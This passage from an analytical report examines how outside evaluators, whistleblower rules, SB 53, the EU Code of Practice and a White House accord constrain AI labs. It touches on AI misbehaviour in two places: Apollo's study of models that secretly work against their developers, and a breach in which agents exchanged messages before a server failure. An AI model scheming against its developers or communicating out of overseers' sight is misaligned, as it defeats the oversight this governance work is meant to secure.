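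Outsiders cannot easily check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence they had to leave out. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

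The second reason is serious, since a public list of what speeds up AI research would probably speed it up elsewhere. But McCandlish's shares are worth $17 billion or more at the prices above, and the safety and commercial reasons both favour secrecy. Someone without shares could more credibly decide which passages to remove. Anthropic's formal procedure comes close to this by asking reviewers to judge its redactions and publish their opinion, but the reviewers cannot restore the missing text.

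### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company named the first four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Main known limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
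| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Not given |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not given | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will publish some findings |

The assessors will see much more than outsiders usually do. They may get unfinished models, training data, source code and monitoring records, depending on the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to at least one unreleased model and to the raw text that models write while reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

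OpenAI still controls most of the terms. It approves each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower.

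Conversations with staff are the most contested part of the arrangement. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standard yet exists for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

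OpenAI has a legitimate interest in limiting who discusses its secrets with visitors. But a list of approved contacts does the most harm in the case an assessor should care about, when a junior engineer knows about a problem that managers have not recognised or do not want to discuss. Before the Hugging Face breach, one team had noticed agents exchanging messages, and a different team responded to the later server failure. An assessor restricted to approved contacts might have met only the second team.

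Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. Transluce has a similar right and will publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

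These disclosure rights are the best feature of the arrangement because a lab that blocks an assessor at least has to do so in public. But they work only if someone acts on the disclosure, and readers may struggle to tell a trivial refusal from a serious one.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It also cites the earlier Hugging Face investigation, in which two METR staff and a third researcher had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers warned that those agents had much worse judgement than people. Apollo's four months may matter as much as its permissions, because assessors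 need time to use the access they are given.

Goodfire has the most awkward position of the four. thezvi relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the help. Goodfire's refusal shows that it is clearly not desperate to please OpenAI, but its founders may hope for another offer.

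None of the assessors can block a training run or a release. They are most likely to have influence through the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which can halt a release. If Transluce cannot settle a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, it can appeal to executives and the committee, or go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive all of Transluce's findings unredacted, including those on internal models that the public will never see.

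Transluce's work will give the committee detailed evidence about OpenAI's tests that does not come from OpenAI's managers, which it has largely lacked. Its members could use that evidence to ask why a test missed something or to delay a model. But Transluce will start in early December and finish in January, so the committee cannot use this work for any model released before then.

The assessors will also leave a large gap, since thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that OpenAI's tests are excellent without learning whether the chief executive ignored them. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions. That would be more useful for certification than anything in the first phase.

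Mathur reports that Anthropic has made the same kind of commitment to embedded evaluators and that Amodei wants the law to require them. McCandlish said METR's study was separate from that programme but illustrated why it would be useful. It is not clear who Anthropic's embedded evaluators will be or whether they will be free to speak to any employee they choose. METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers for its study, and McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions. On the evidence so far, Anthropic has let outsiders examine a more sensitive question than OpenAI has, but has then withheld more of what they found.

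### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their governance practices, how they use outside assessors, and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

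The law can expose a bad decision and punish a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not let California refuse a launch. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Amodei's holding in Anthropic gains or loses $1 million when the company's share price moves by about 0.006%.

A company also chooses what to promise in the document that the law makes binding, so it can make modest promises, keep them all, and still make a reckless decision about Heron. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin criticised this framework as weaker and said it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of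 SB 53 than the one that passed.

The whistleblower rules may do more. If an employee who works on serious safety risks tells the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer cannot punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform directors and officers every quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to share it with that person. Anthropic's policy has a special rule for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer but none for complaints about the chief executive, a gap the law partly fills.

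The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks, so a sales manager or a contractor who came across evidence that executives had misled the board would have to rely on other laws. An employee would also have to judge whether a danger was specific enough to qualify before knowing how a court would rule. Boeing's survey suggests that many people still worry about retaliation even when a reporting channel exists.

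The EU goes further. The safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, calls for companies to assign separate responsibility for managing severe risks, monitoring them, overseeing them at board level and checking that the whole system works. This resembles the three lines model that Schuett recommended. The code also calls for companies to set staff incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, remind workers of the whistleblower policy annually, and use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

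The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. The Commission is therefore the only one of these outside bodies with the legal power to block a model. But it would normally act after a model had reached the market, and it could not easily stop a company in San Francisco from training Heron or using it internally.

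### The White House accord

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It commits them to internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could expose weak controls if the company let it publish, and a board committee could block a decision only if the company gave it that power.

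ITPro reports that OpenAI has already cited its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds the claim plausible. But an auditor of safety controls would normally check whether the company did what its rules require, and the November projects mostly examine models and tests. If OpenAI counts them as the audit, it will have met the commitment without anyone checking how it makes its scaling decisions.

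The accord's value will depend largely on who selects and pays the auditors. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, a board committee, not the chief executive, must choose the outside auditors who check the accounts. A similar rule would modestly improve safety audits. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would improve the audits more, and the Gujarat trial is a reason to think it would change what auditors report.

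The committee requirement may change very little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had board safety committees before the share sale. It could matter more at Google, because no committee of Alphabet's board is publicly known to have power over model releases. If Alphabet gave a board committee with no Google executives on it the authority to stop a launch, it would have a check that none of Google DeepMind's internal councils provides.
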